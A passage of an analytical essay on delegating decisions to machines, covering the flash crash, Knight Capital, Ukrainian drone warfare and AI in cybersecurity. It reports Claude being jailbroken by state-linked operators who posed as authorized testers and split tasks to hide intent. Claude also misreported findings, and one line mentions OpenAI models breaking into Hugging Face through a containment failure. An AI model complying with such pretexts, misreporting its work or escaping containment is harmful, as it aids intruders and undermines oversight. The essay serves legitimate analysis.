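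The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. High-frequency traders and other market makers bought some of them at first, but their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. By 2:45 p.m., standing orders to buy had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day. The collapse spread to individual shares and funds. Within 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

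Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and prices was the same during the crash as on the three previous days, while it changed for slower market makers. Machines can contribute to a crash while working as their owners intended, if nobody has planned for how they will behave together.

The program that set off the crash was not competing on speed. People had chosen its size, its pace and its lack of a price limit, and they had minutes to stop it. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can amplify a mistake within minutes, but it provides little evidence about whether competition had forced anyone to accept that risk.

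### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, Knight Capital, which handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares, nearly destroyed itself without any action by a rival. The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held a function that had been unused since 2003. A counter used to stop this function when a customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and didn't retest the function.

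In July 2012, Knight prepared new software for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on August 1. The new software reused the switch that had once activated the old function. A technician copied the new software to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring anyone to check. When the market opened that day, orders sent to the eighth server activated the old function, which kept trading long after those orders were filled.

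Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

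Although the trades happened at machine speed, 45 minutes was plenty of time for someone to disconnect the router. Senior staff could see unusual positions building up as the market opened, but they lacked a display that showed the limits, a quick way to find the source, and instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without this information, their supervision was close to nominal.

Competition may have contributed. The SEC approved the exchange's new program on July 3, less than a month before it started, and a broker that wasn't ready would have had to keep its customers waiting. But the SEC blamed missing checks and procedures. Having a second technician review the servers would have cost Knight very little and wouldn't have slowed its trading.

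### Brakes that firms and exchanges can use

The flash crash provides the best-known evidence for trading halts. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at CME stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executed none until it reopened with an auction. Futures prices then steadied and soon began to recover. One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, though the timing is striking. The halt covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling.

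American regulators later limited sudden moves in individual shares and set new thresholds for halting the whole stock market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 percent, which happened four times in March 2020. Halts can also cause problems. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual securities more than 1,200 times. Many of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which are hard to price when trading in the shares they hold has stopped.

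A pre-trade risk check blocks an order before it reaches the exchange. SEC rules adopted in 2010 require brokers to have automatic checks for erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. Knight was already subject to these rules. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were building up, but hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion. At the average rate those positions grew, a working limit would have stopped the router in about a second.

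This is strong evidence both that the check would have worked and that a rule can fail even when a firm believes it complies. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the requirements. The firm later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, a small fraction of its loss.

Kill switches, which stop a system and may cancel its outstanding orders, are a cruder backup. European rules have required algorithmic traders to have one since 2018. No person could press a switch in time to affect a race lasting 46 microseconds, but at Knight a manual switch could have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. Knight had automatic shutdowns, triggered by losses, for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but none for the router.

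Speed bumps are delays that exchanges deliberately add to orders. The US exchange IEX adds 350 microseconds, which gives it time to reprice certain standing orders before faster traders can exploit their outdated prices. The SEC approved that design in 2016 but rejected a different design from Cboe EDGA, another exchange, in 2020. A speed bump at one exchange may also move the problem to others. In a model by Brolley and Cimon, better-informed traders concentrate on the exchange without a delay.

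Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough change called frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price. Being five microseconds faster would matter only if the news arrived in the last five microseconds before an auction, a chance of one in 20,000. In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, the two rivals would have to outbid each other, pushing the price from £10.00 towards £10.03 and leaving little to gain from sniping.

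In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues also argued that batching would make small flash crashes less likely. This is plausible, since CME reopened with an auction in 2010, but still mostly theoretical. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that major exchanges have not adopted batching, although some have tested related designs. Simulations in this field can be fragile. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a model of latency arbitrage and found that many of its conclusions depended on how they interpreted one trading strategy.

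Exchanges also make money from the race by selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers near their own. To keep earning from the race, the blockchain platform Arbitrum began auctioning a 200-millisecond head start, which the winner holds for a minute at a time. Traders had previously sent many copies of the same transaction, hoping one would arrive first, and paid fees for the copies that failed. Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with similar networks and found that duplicates fell and the platform's revenue rose. The auction did not make the contest more equal, because traders without the head start failed more often when several were after the same opportunity.

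Auctioning a head start or processing orders in batches every tenth of a second would reduce the reward for extreme speed. Neither would put people back in charge of individual orders, because even a tenth of a second is too short for a person to approve a trade.

### Who could stop a war for five seconds

CME could stop the futures market because every order in that contract had to pass through its computers. No trader could continue during the pause, so none fell behind a rival. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices, and regulators can demand records, impose fines and ban a firm from the market. Firms have good reason to obey because they want to trade again the next day.

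Even in finance, a single exchange often can't slow the race for speed by itself. When Aquilina and colleagues wrote, American shares traded on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues. An exchange that slowed down alone could lose business to the rest, so a common slowdown needed a regulator with power over all of them.

Nobody stands between two armies the way an exchange stands between traders. Drone strikes don't pass through a shared computer that could hold them for five seconds, and nobody can cancel a strike after it has killed someone. In a flash war, each government could stop only its own weapons, and the first to do so might leave itself exposed. A ceasefire is the closest equivalent to a trading halt, but people have to negotiate it, and either side can refuse.

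The safeguards that Knight lacked can be adopted without a shared authority to impose them. The commander by the river could cap the number of strikes her drones make in an hour, have software compare the targets they hit with the ones her pilots approved, and shut the drones down automatically if the two don't match. These checks would protect her own trucks whatever the other side did. But if they slow her drones, only her side is at a disadvantage, whereas the SEC's rule applies to every broker with direct access to the market.

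## Electronic warfare and the drone war in Ukraine

The commander by the river can compare her drones' strikes with her pilots' approvals only while the drones and pilots are in contact. Her opponent can break that contact with a radio transmitter that fits in a backpack. Her drones can then crash or, if she allowed it before takeoff, finish the attack without a pilot.

Electronic warfare means jamming, spoofing or locating an enemy's radio, radar and navigation signals, and protecting one's own. In Ukraine, it has led both armies to let software do more of the flying. There is much less evidence that they let it choose targets, and news reports about "AI drones" often confuse the two.

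### How a jammer cuts the link

Both sides use first-person-view (FPV) drones for much of their short-range attacking. The pilot wears goggles that show the drone's camera feed. Radio carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the feed back to the pilot. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so that the drone can't pick out the commands or the pilot can't see the feed.

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington research institute CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with drone manufacturers. It describes portable Russian jammers that protect a valuable vehicle or position out to about 200–300 meters, and much larger generator-powered ones that disrupt wide areas.

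Even a weak jammer can drown out a pilot's radio, because the drone gets closer to the jammer as it gets farther from the pilot. Suppose a pilot 10 kilometers from a truck transmits 1 watt on one channel. A jammer on the truck also transmits 1 watt, but spreads it evenly over 900 channels because its crew doesn't know which one the pilot is using. Radio power falls with the square of distance in open air, so the noise on the pilot's channel becomes as strong as the pilot's signal when the drone is about 320 meters from the truck. At 100 meters, the noise is 11 times as strong.

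Jamming tends to cut the pilot's video in the last few seconds, when the pilot could best tell a truck from an ambulance. Hills can also cut it, even without jamming, because a drone that drops behind one loses its radio signal.

Armies also jam the satellite signals that drones, bombs and shells use to find their position, or spoof them to give false coordinates. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026) cites Ukrainian specialists who said that Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur precision artillery shells from 70 percent to 6 percent during Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

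### Radios and cables that keep the pilot

Early in the war, Russia jammed drones from trucks, and Ukrainian drone crews responded with signal amplifiers, remote antennas and extra batteries. During 2023, according to Kostiuk and colleagues, jammers shrank from truck-sized systems to devices weighing 1 to 30 kilograms. Jammer operators also learned to detect a drone's frequency and jam it specifically.

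Drone makers then changed frequencies. For *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy interviewed 38 Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, officials, manufacturers and specialists. In 2023, FPV drones mostly used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and the armies had too few jammers at the front to cover them all. Newer digital radios also hop between frequencies in a sequence shared by the drone and the pilot's controller. Software picks the next frequency, while the pilot still flies the drone and chooses the target.

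Some drones carry Ukrainian SIM cards, which also keep a person in control by letting an operator steer the drone over the mobile phone network.

A fiber-optic drone avoids radio by unreeling a glass cable, about as thin as a hair, that carries the pilot's commands and the video. The enemy has no radio signal to jam or detect, and the pilot hands no decisions over to the machine. The cable can even improve the pilot's control, because the picture stays clear until impact and the drone can fly into basements and tunnels where radio signals don't reach.

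Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", first documented Russian fiber-optic drones on March 7, 2024. Molloy reports that Ukrainians had copied them a week later. But Ukraine seems to have had the idea first. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that their company built one in 2022, when 500 meters of cable cost $1,000, a price at which 20 kilometers would have cost $40,000. Kostiuk and colleagues likewise found that Ukraine experimented early but struggled to increase production, while Russia expanded its own from November 2024.

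In January 2026, both sides' drone cables typically reached 15 to 25 kilometers. Later reports put the range at 40 to 50 kilometers, or up to 65 for some Russian drones. The spool is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive and turns less easily. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, pilots had to fly slowly to keep the cable from catching on trees, and Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns.

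Kostiuk and colleagues overstate the effect of fiber-optic drones when they write that these drones made the jamming race obsolete. One of Molloy's interviewees said radio-controlled drones were still relevant, and another described sending one drone ahead to destroy the jamming station so that the others could follow.

### Software for the last stretch

Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to its target without a pilot's signal. CSIS describes how this works on the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system. The pilot flies the drone towards the front while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the link. If the link is failing, the pilot can switch on cruise control, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area. The pilot then finds a target and locks on to it, and the software flies the drone into it. If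 the link still works, the pilot can adjust the point of impact.

The pilot chooses the target, and the machine then takes over the steering. The simplest systems follow a patch of contrast in the image without identifying the object. More advanced ones recognize the type of object, which helps them stay locked on when something partly hides it.

If jamming cuts the link when a drone is 300 meters from a target truck, the pilot can no longer call off the strike, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the truck. At 72 kilometers an hour, the drone takes 15 seconds to cover that distance.

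CSIS reports that this kind of guidance raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. These figures are estimates from interviews. People from several Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed on them, but some of the companies sell the technology. Nobody appears to have compared guided and unguided drones under the same conditions.

The comparison also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. Guidance may therefore improve a novice's results about fivefold but only double an expert's. A mission may also count as a success if the drone hits a tank anywhere, even though only a hit on a weak spot would destroy it.

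The estimates also depend on which flights they include. Terminal guidance can't help a drone that crashes before its pilot finds a target. If 60 percent of drones got close enough to lock on and 75 percent of those hit, only 45 percent of all drones launched would succeed.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its guidance module costs about $50 to $100. The table below assumes that a drone costs $500, that the module adds $100, and that the interview estimates are right.

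| | Share of drones that hit | Drones needed per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot, no guidance | 15% | 6.7 | $3,300 |
| Skilled pilot, no guidance | 40% | 2.5 | $1,250 |
| Terminal guidance | 75% | 1.3 | $800 |

At these prices, the module pays for itself if it raises a typical pilot's hit rate from 15 to just over 18 percent, so it would be worth buying even if the interviewees had greatly exaggerated its effect.

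In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. That share is a poor guide to the 2026 fleet, because production has grown and many units add modules to drones they already have. By early 2025, The Fourth Law was supplying dozens of drone manufacturers. Kostiuk and colleagues list terminal guidance among the main uses of AI at the front, and report that Russia has added automatic guidance to the Lancet, a drone that circles over an area before diving at a target.

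The highest success rate comes from a different task, intercepting other drones. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones succeed up to 95 percent of the time with AI assistance. That figure is an upper limit, and the article gives no rate for interceptors without AI. Giving software more autonomy is also less risky in this task because the target has nobody on board.

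### Finding the way by camera

Drones that fly hundreds of kilometers into Russia lose satellite navigation as well as contact with their pilots. CSIS describes a belt of electronic warfare systems about 60 kilometers wide along the border. To cross it, some Ukrainian drones compare camera images with stored satellite images and terrain data. Software then works out where the drone is and how to get back on its route. People still choose the route and the destination.

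A drone's flight plan may contain more than 1,000 points, and an operator of the long-range Lyutyi drone told CSIS that each mission came with 15 to 20 pages of minute-by-minute instructions. The Lyutyi could fly the route itself, but at the time of the study a person usually flew the final approach by hand, even to a target more than 1,250 kilometers away. Ukrainian officials wouldn't explain how operators stayed in contact with the drone.

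Better satellite receivers also help weapons resist jamming. An antenna with several elements can detect a signal's direction and filter out noise from the ground. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russia has fitted weapons with such antennas and better processors, which make ordinary jamming largely ineffective. Ukrainian units have responded with false coordinates and corrupted data. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) suggests that Russia is ahead. Researchers attribute the bombs' improved accuracy this year to modernized satellite navigation, which does not give the bombs any autonomy in selecting targets.

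### Who picks the target

Automatic target recognition software finds and labels objects in an image. ZIR, a Ukrainian system in the CSIS study, detects soldiers, tanks, artillery, trucks, minivans and civilian cars, and locks on from a kilometer away. The software takes over the search for targets. A person remains in the loop if the drone needs the pilot's approval before attacking, but otherwise the software also chooses what to attack.

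The two modes can use nearly the same equipment. In his June 2026 article *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, Craig S. Smith recalls that the systems he examined in March could navigate, keep going under jamming and complete a strike by themselves, but still needed a person to choose the target.

The main claim that Ukraine has gone further comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company. He told New Scientist about a trial in mid-2024 near the town of Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes how ten drones cut their communications, searched an area and attacked what they found. Kokhanovskyy called this "Terminator mode". The operators had no video of the attack, so they sent other drones afterwards, which showed that it had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck.

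Kyiv hasn't confirmed the trial, and the account comes from a man who sells drones and has a reason to promote them. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that he also told New Scientist his company hadn't repeated the trial. If the account is true, Ukraine had such a weapon two years ago and didn't rush to use it widely. It may have held back out of restraint, or because drones programmed to kill everything they see are of little use near its own troops.

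UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defense ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stage of an interception. Small Wars Journal describes the same policy as a ban on using AI in that stage. Taken literally, such a ban would outlaw ordinary terminal guidance, so UNITED24 Media's account fits Ukrainian practice better.

Other 2026 sources mostly describe people choosing the targets. Kostiuk and colleagues found in February that human operators kept control over lethal decisions. In September, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS or a constant link") reported that AI could navigate, recognize targets and correct a drone's course under jamming, but couldn't yet fully replace the operator.

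It is getting harder to tell whether a person or the drone chose the target, though. Naidonova's *«Спинити розвиток вже неможливо»* (2026) ("Development can no longer be stopped") describes the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March that its AI helps it pick out a particular target, lock on and strike, and that it can work with or without a pilot. Their description doesn't make clear whether a person selects the target beforehand when the drone works without a pilot.

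The better-documented case of a machine choosing its targets is Russian. On July 3, 2026, Beskrestnov reported that Russian forces had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya, a fixed-wing attack drone, in large numbers around the city of Zaporizhzhia. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, notes that the drones may evade conventional drone detectors. Many detectors work by picking up radio signals, so a drone that doesn't transmit is harder to detect and to jam.

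Three days later, a Molniya exploded near a gas station in the city and killed three people. Investigators found recognition software in its wreckage, as Katola reported. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that operators had first directed the drone towards a particular place. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) describes it as guided entirely by AI. Both accounts can be true if operators chose the area and software chose the target within it. The drone had no human in the loop for the decision to attack a particular target.

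This account comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage. Recognition software shows that a drone could have chosen its own target, but to rule out a pilot on that flight, investigators would also need to show that the drone had no working link to one. It is also unclear how common these drones are. Beskrestnov spoke of mass use, while the later reports called the system experimental, and neither gave a number.

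In September, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, warned of the danger of losing control of military AI, according to 24 Kanal's *Автономність без контролю* ("Autonomy without control", 2026).

### Jammers that choose their own response

Armies might also hand jamming to machines. In the earlier example, a 1-watt jammer could match the pilot's signal only within about 320 meters if its crew didn't know the pilot's channel. If the crew identified the channel and put all the jammer's power into it, the jammer could match the signal from 5 kilometers away.

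A human operator can jam a drone that stays on one frequency, but is too slow to jam one that hops between frequencies. A radio that hops 100 times a second changes channel about 20 times in the 200 milliseconds an operator needs to react. Software would have to detect the signal, classify it, choose a response and transmit within a few milliseconds.

Armies have some of the parts for such a system. Kostiuk and colleagues describe software-defined radios, which can switch tasks by changing programs. Operators can record an enemy signal, let software analyze it, and program a response that needs less power than jamming with plain noise. But Kostiuk and colleagues treat "cognitive" systems, which would choose frequencies and data protocols by themselves during a fight, as something Ukraine must plan for. This suggests that such systems were not in general use there as of February 2026. Armies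 keep their best jammers secret, so the public evidence could easily be out of date.

People would still have to decide beforehand which frequencies the jammer must never jam, how much power it may use, and where and when it may transmit. These limits matter because jammers also disrupt their own side's signals. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces at the time of the CSIS study complained that friendly jamming often interfered with Ukrainian drones, and Kostiuk and colleagues found that units often have to coordinate jamming down to the platoon level. An automatic jammer that mistook a friendly signal for an enemy one could bring down its own side's drones before anybody noticed. An operator could switch the jammer off but couldn't veto an individual response in time.

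Robert Work's exception for electronic warfare seems reasonable for the jammer itself, which attacks a signal, but better jamming also changes what the enemy needs from its drones. If a pilot can lock on to a target from a kilometer away and loses contact at 320 meters, terminal guidance is enough. If the pilot loses contact at 5 kilometers, the camera may not yet have a target in view, and the drone must either find one by itself or turn back. Automated jamming could therefore push the other side from using drones that steer themselves to a target the pilot has chosen to using drones that choose their own targets.

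### Whether an even match explains it

The fight between drones and jammers may be nearly even, although the war as a whole is not. The two armies copy each other quickly, which seems to fit the parity claim. Ukrainians copied the Russian fiber-optic drone in a week, and CSIS found that either side can reproduce the other's hardware within weeks. But similar equipment doesn't mean equal odds. Kostiuk and colleagues describe Russia as larger and conventionally superior, though they note that neither side can control the air over the front. Kostiuk and colleagues, CSIS and Molloy did not measure the odds in the drone fight or in the wider war.

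Fast copying also reduces the benefit of delegating first. In the river game, a commander's advantage from delegating alone lasts only until her opponent delegates too, for example a week later. Software may protect an advantage for longer, which is why Ukrainian companies encrypt theirs. The code in the Molniya was readable, so Ukrainian engineers could study how it recognized targets and perhaps how to fool it.

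A lost link, by contrast, is a reason for autonomy at any balance of forces, because the cost calculation above doesn't depend on how strong the enemy is. The river commander would want terminal guidance against a militia with a few jammers, or against an enemy with none if hills blocked the signal. Guidance also helps drones hit moving vehicles. CSIS reports that the radio link can add two to three seconds of delay, during which a truck at 60 kilometers an hour moves 33 to 50 meters.

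Still, some weak enemies have been unable to jam drones. The American company Skydio told CSIS that its X2 drone used fixed frequencies because it followed US military requirements from the early 2010s. Those requirements assumed wars like the ones in Iraq and Afghanistan, where drones faced little or no jamming. The X2 did badly against Russian jammers in Ukraine. Very unequal wars may therefore have put less pressure on armies to build drones that could operate without a radio link. This partly supports the parity claim, but the difference may not last now that weak enemies could use jammers weighing a kilogram.

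Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is another motive for giving drones more autonomy. Its officers told CSIS that they had to replace people with machines at the front, and soldiers can learn to use the guidance software in half an hour to a day. This fits the view that weakness pushes a side to delegate to machines. But Russia, which has more people, has the clearest case in 2026 of a drone choosing its own target.

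Both armies could counter jamming without giving up their pilots, and did so on a large scale with fiber-optic cables, frequency-hopping radios and better antennas. They still developed terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone on its final approach, partly because a cable is heavy and can't reach a refinery 1,000 kilometers away, and partly because guidance makes an average pilot more effective. Most of these reasons would also apply against a stronger or weaker enemy.

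Comparing sectors of the front line would be a better test, because both jamming and the balance of forces vary along it. If parity leads armies to delegate more to drones, units in evenly matched sectors should let their drones choose targets more often than units facing equally heavy jamming in lopsided sectors. If armies delegate because jamming cuts the drone's link to its operator, the amount of jamming should predict what drones are allowed to do, and the balance of forces should add little to the prediction. Both armies presumably have much of the data for this comparison, but neither is likely to publish it during the war.

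## Cyber attack and defense

In Ukraine, each army needed days or weeks to copy the other's equipment. Attackers on computer networks may need only hours to learn from a defender's repairs. When programmers fix open-source software, whose code anyone can read, the changed lines show where the flaw was. An attacker can work backward from those lines to an exploit, a working method of abusing the flaw, and try it on every computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix.

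Suppose a hospital's booking website has a flaw that lets a stranger run commands on its server. Attackers have to find the flaw and write an exploit. The software's maintainers have to find it too, then write and release a patch, which the hospital has to install. AI can do much of this work for either side, so computer security is a promising place to look for evenly matched rivals.

### How long each stage takes

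Attackers often exploit a flaw before a patch for it is released. Google's security researchers measure the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives this average as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, where a negative number means the attack came before the patch.

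The average of −7 days could come from a few very early attacks, even if most came after the patch. For example, the average would be −7 days if attackers exploited nine flaws the day after the patch and a tenth 79 days before it. In one real case in 2026, a hosting company saw attempts to exploit cPanel, a program for managing websites, about 64 days before the public warning, according to webhosting.today (2026).

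Individual cases indicate how fast AI can make the other stages. A security firm found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within days of starting an AI-assisted audit, according to Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*. In a 2025 contest, AI systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Installing patches takes much longer. SafeBreach (2026) compiled averages of 55 days for devices and networks and 74 days for applications, though it sells security testing and so has some interest in alarming numbers.

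| Stage | Latest figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | a few days | Calif's audit of PHP, 2026 |
| First attack | 7 days before the patch | Google's average, 2025 |
| Writing a patch | 45 minutes | AI systems in DARPA's contest, 2025 |
| Releasing a patch | 81 days after discovery | PHP, 2026 |
| Installing a patch | 55 to 74 days | averages in SafeBreach's compilation, 2024 |

These figures come from different software and different years, so they can't be combined into one timeline. But writing the patch is no longer the slow part. Faster patching can't stop an attack that comes before the patch. To stop such an attack, the hospital has to notice the intruder and block the connection or cut off the affected machine.

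A defender may have little time to respond. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang, and the median delay before that handoff was 22 seconds in 2025. The second group still needs time to explore the network and do damage, so a person who responds in ten minutes may not be too late, but every minute of waiting lets the intruders get further.

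### The same models with different burdens

Attackers and defenders may be about equally good at finding flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that Calif found a critical PHP flaw using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and that the security company Wiz independently found both of the flaws that PHP later fixed. If two friendly teams could find such flaws, a criminal team with a similar model might have found them too.

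The hospital can be at high risk even when defenders and attackers are equally likely to find each flaw first. If its software has 20 serious flaws and defenders have a 50 percent chance of finding each one before an attacker does, their chance of finding all 20 first is about one in a million. But defenders have the advantage that one patch can protect every user who installs it, while an attacker whose flaw is patched has to start again.

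Defenders also have an advantage if they keep their source code secret, because they can show it to their own AI while attackers have to study the finished program. PHP lacks this advantage because anyone can read its code. Defenders may also get better models, which helps only until attackers have equally good ones. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, notes that OpenAI gave open-source projects access to security models that it otherwise restricts.

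The attackers' main advantage is that their mistakes do them little harm. If an exploit fails, they can change it and try again. A hospital tests a patch before installing it because a bad one may take down its booking site. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports a suggestion by Jan Schaumann, a security architect at Akamai, that organizations could update all their machines weekly. He acknowledged that long testing procedures and contracts make this hard for large organizations. Attackers are not bound by such contracts and do not bear the losses from an outage.

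### DARPA's contest for unattended defenders

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test how well software could find and fix flaws without human help. In the final, systems from seven teams ran unattended for about 143 hours. Organizers gave them 53 tasks based on real open-source programs and planted 63 flaws in the code. A system scored points for an input that made a program fail, and more points for a patch that prevented the failure without breaking anything else. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

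Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11. DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task, but Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost of each successful submission. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. A single system would have cost less, since the seven often worked on the same flaws.

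The winning system, from Team Atlanta, scored 393 points, against 219 for the runner-up. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the code and records and found that most of the gap between teams came from whether their systems kept running. One task needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably disrupted two of the leading systems. After another team's scheduling computer ran out of memory, that team's system produced only repeated demonstrations of a single flaw, more than 1,200 in all. An engineer might have fixed the problem quickly, but nobody was allowed to step in.

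The scoring favored speed. A last-minute submission earned half the points of an immediate one, while a system that was wrong 60 percent of the time on a task lost only 13 percent of its points for that task. Even so, the accuracy penalty dropped Theori from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money. Only 32 percent of its patch submissions were accurate. Accuracy would matter much more to a hospital than it did under these rules.

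The contest had no attackers and required every team's system to be fully autonomous, so its results can't show whether an even match pushes defenders to delegate. They do show what defenders could have gained by delegating in August 2025, and the gains have grown since. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that one autonomous run had confirmed and written patches for 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system on most servers. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

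People still have to decide whether to accept the patches. If each review took two hours, reviewing 948 patches would keep one person busy for almost a year. Linux maintainers told Tom's Hardware that they were "completely overwhelmed" by reported flaws (*Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*). Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, has moved to updates every two weeks, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). This workload may push maintainers to let AI approve patches as well as write them. Much of it comes from defenders' own tools, so the pressure is more like Ukraine's shortage of pilots than a contest between equals.

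### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Attackers also delegate work to AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. The operators told Claude that it was doing authorized tests for a security firm and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data.

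Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. The operators chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attacking and the use of stolen passwords to get deeper into a network, and decided which data to take. The percentage understates their role because their small share of the work included the most important decisions. They also had to check Claude's work, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

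The operators gave these approvals at points where a mistake would have been hard to reverse. Using a stolen password, for example, can alert the victim, and the attacker can't undo that. This is a plausible reason for the operators to have kept those decisions, though Anthropic didn't establish it. There is also no sign that they delegated the rest because they and their victims were evenly matched. AI let a small team attack many organizations at once, which would be useful against weak targets too.

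The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models was a failure of containment, so it says little about what attackers choose to hand over.

### PHP2Shell

The two flaws known together as PHP2Shell looked very dangerous because about 70 percent of websites use PHP. One corrupts PHP's memory when a request makes it run out of space. The other makes PHP keep using data that is no longer valid. In the worst case, either could let an attacker run commands on a server without a password.

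In 2020, somebody reported a fault related to the first flaw. Auditors found it again in 2024, but it stayed unfixed because nobody had proved that an attacker could exploit it. Calif began its audit on July 30, 2026, and made its first critical finding on August 1. It hadn't expected much, because it believed that every major lab had already searched PHP with AI. The AI made the search fast, but the breakthrough came when Calif's researchers directed it with questions based on a PHP flaw that Stefan Esser, a security researcher, had found in 2004.

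PHP's maintainers led the repair, working in secret for two months with OpenAI, Wiz, the network company Cloudflare and others, who prepared protections for websites in advance. The secrecy mattered because AI could quickly turn news of a flaw into an exploit. But news of the flaws leaked before the patches were released. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first known attempt to exploit them came on October 17, four days before the release. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a suspicious request that reached the company's honeypots, decoy computers set up to record attacks, about 16 hours before the release. The senders may have learned of the flaws from the leak or found them independently.

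The patches came out on October 21. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that many site owners had already gone offline to be safe, and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that limited access. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes other operators spending the day trying to work out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed.

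By October 26, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Perplexity researcher Adel Karimi had also seen 35 attacks succeed against his honeypots, whose setup made the exploit easier. There were no public reports of mass exploitation. The security firm Palo Alto Networks had linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency, but withdrew the claim.

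| | What software did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
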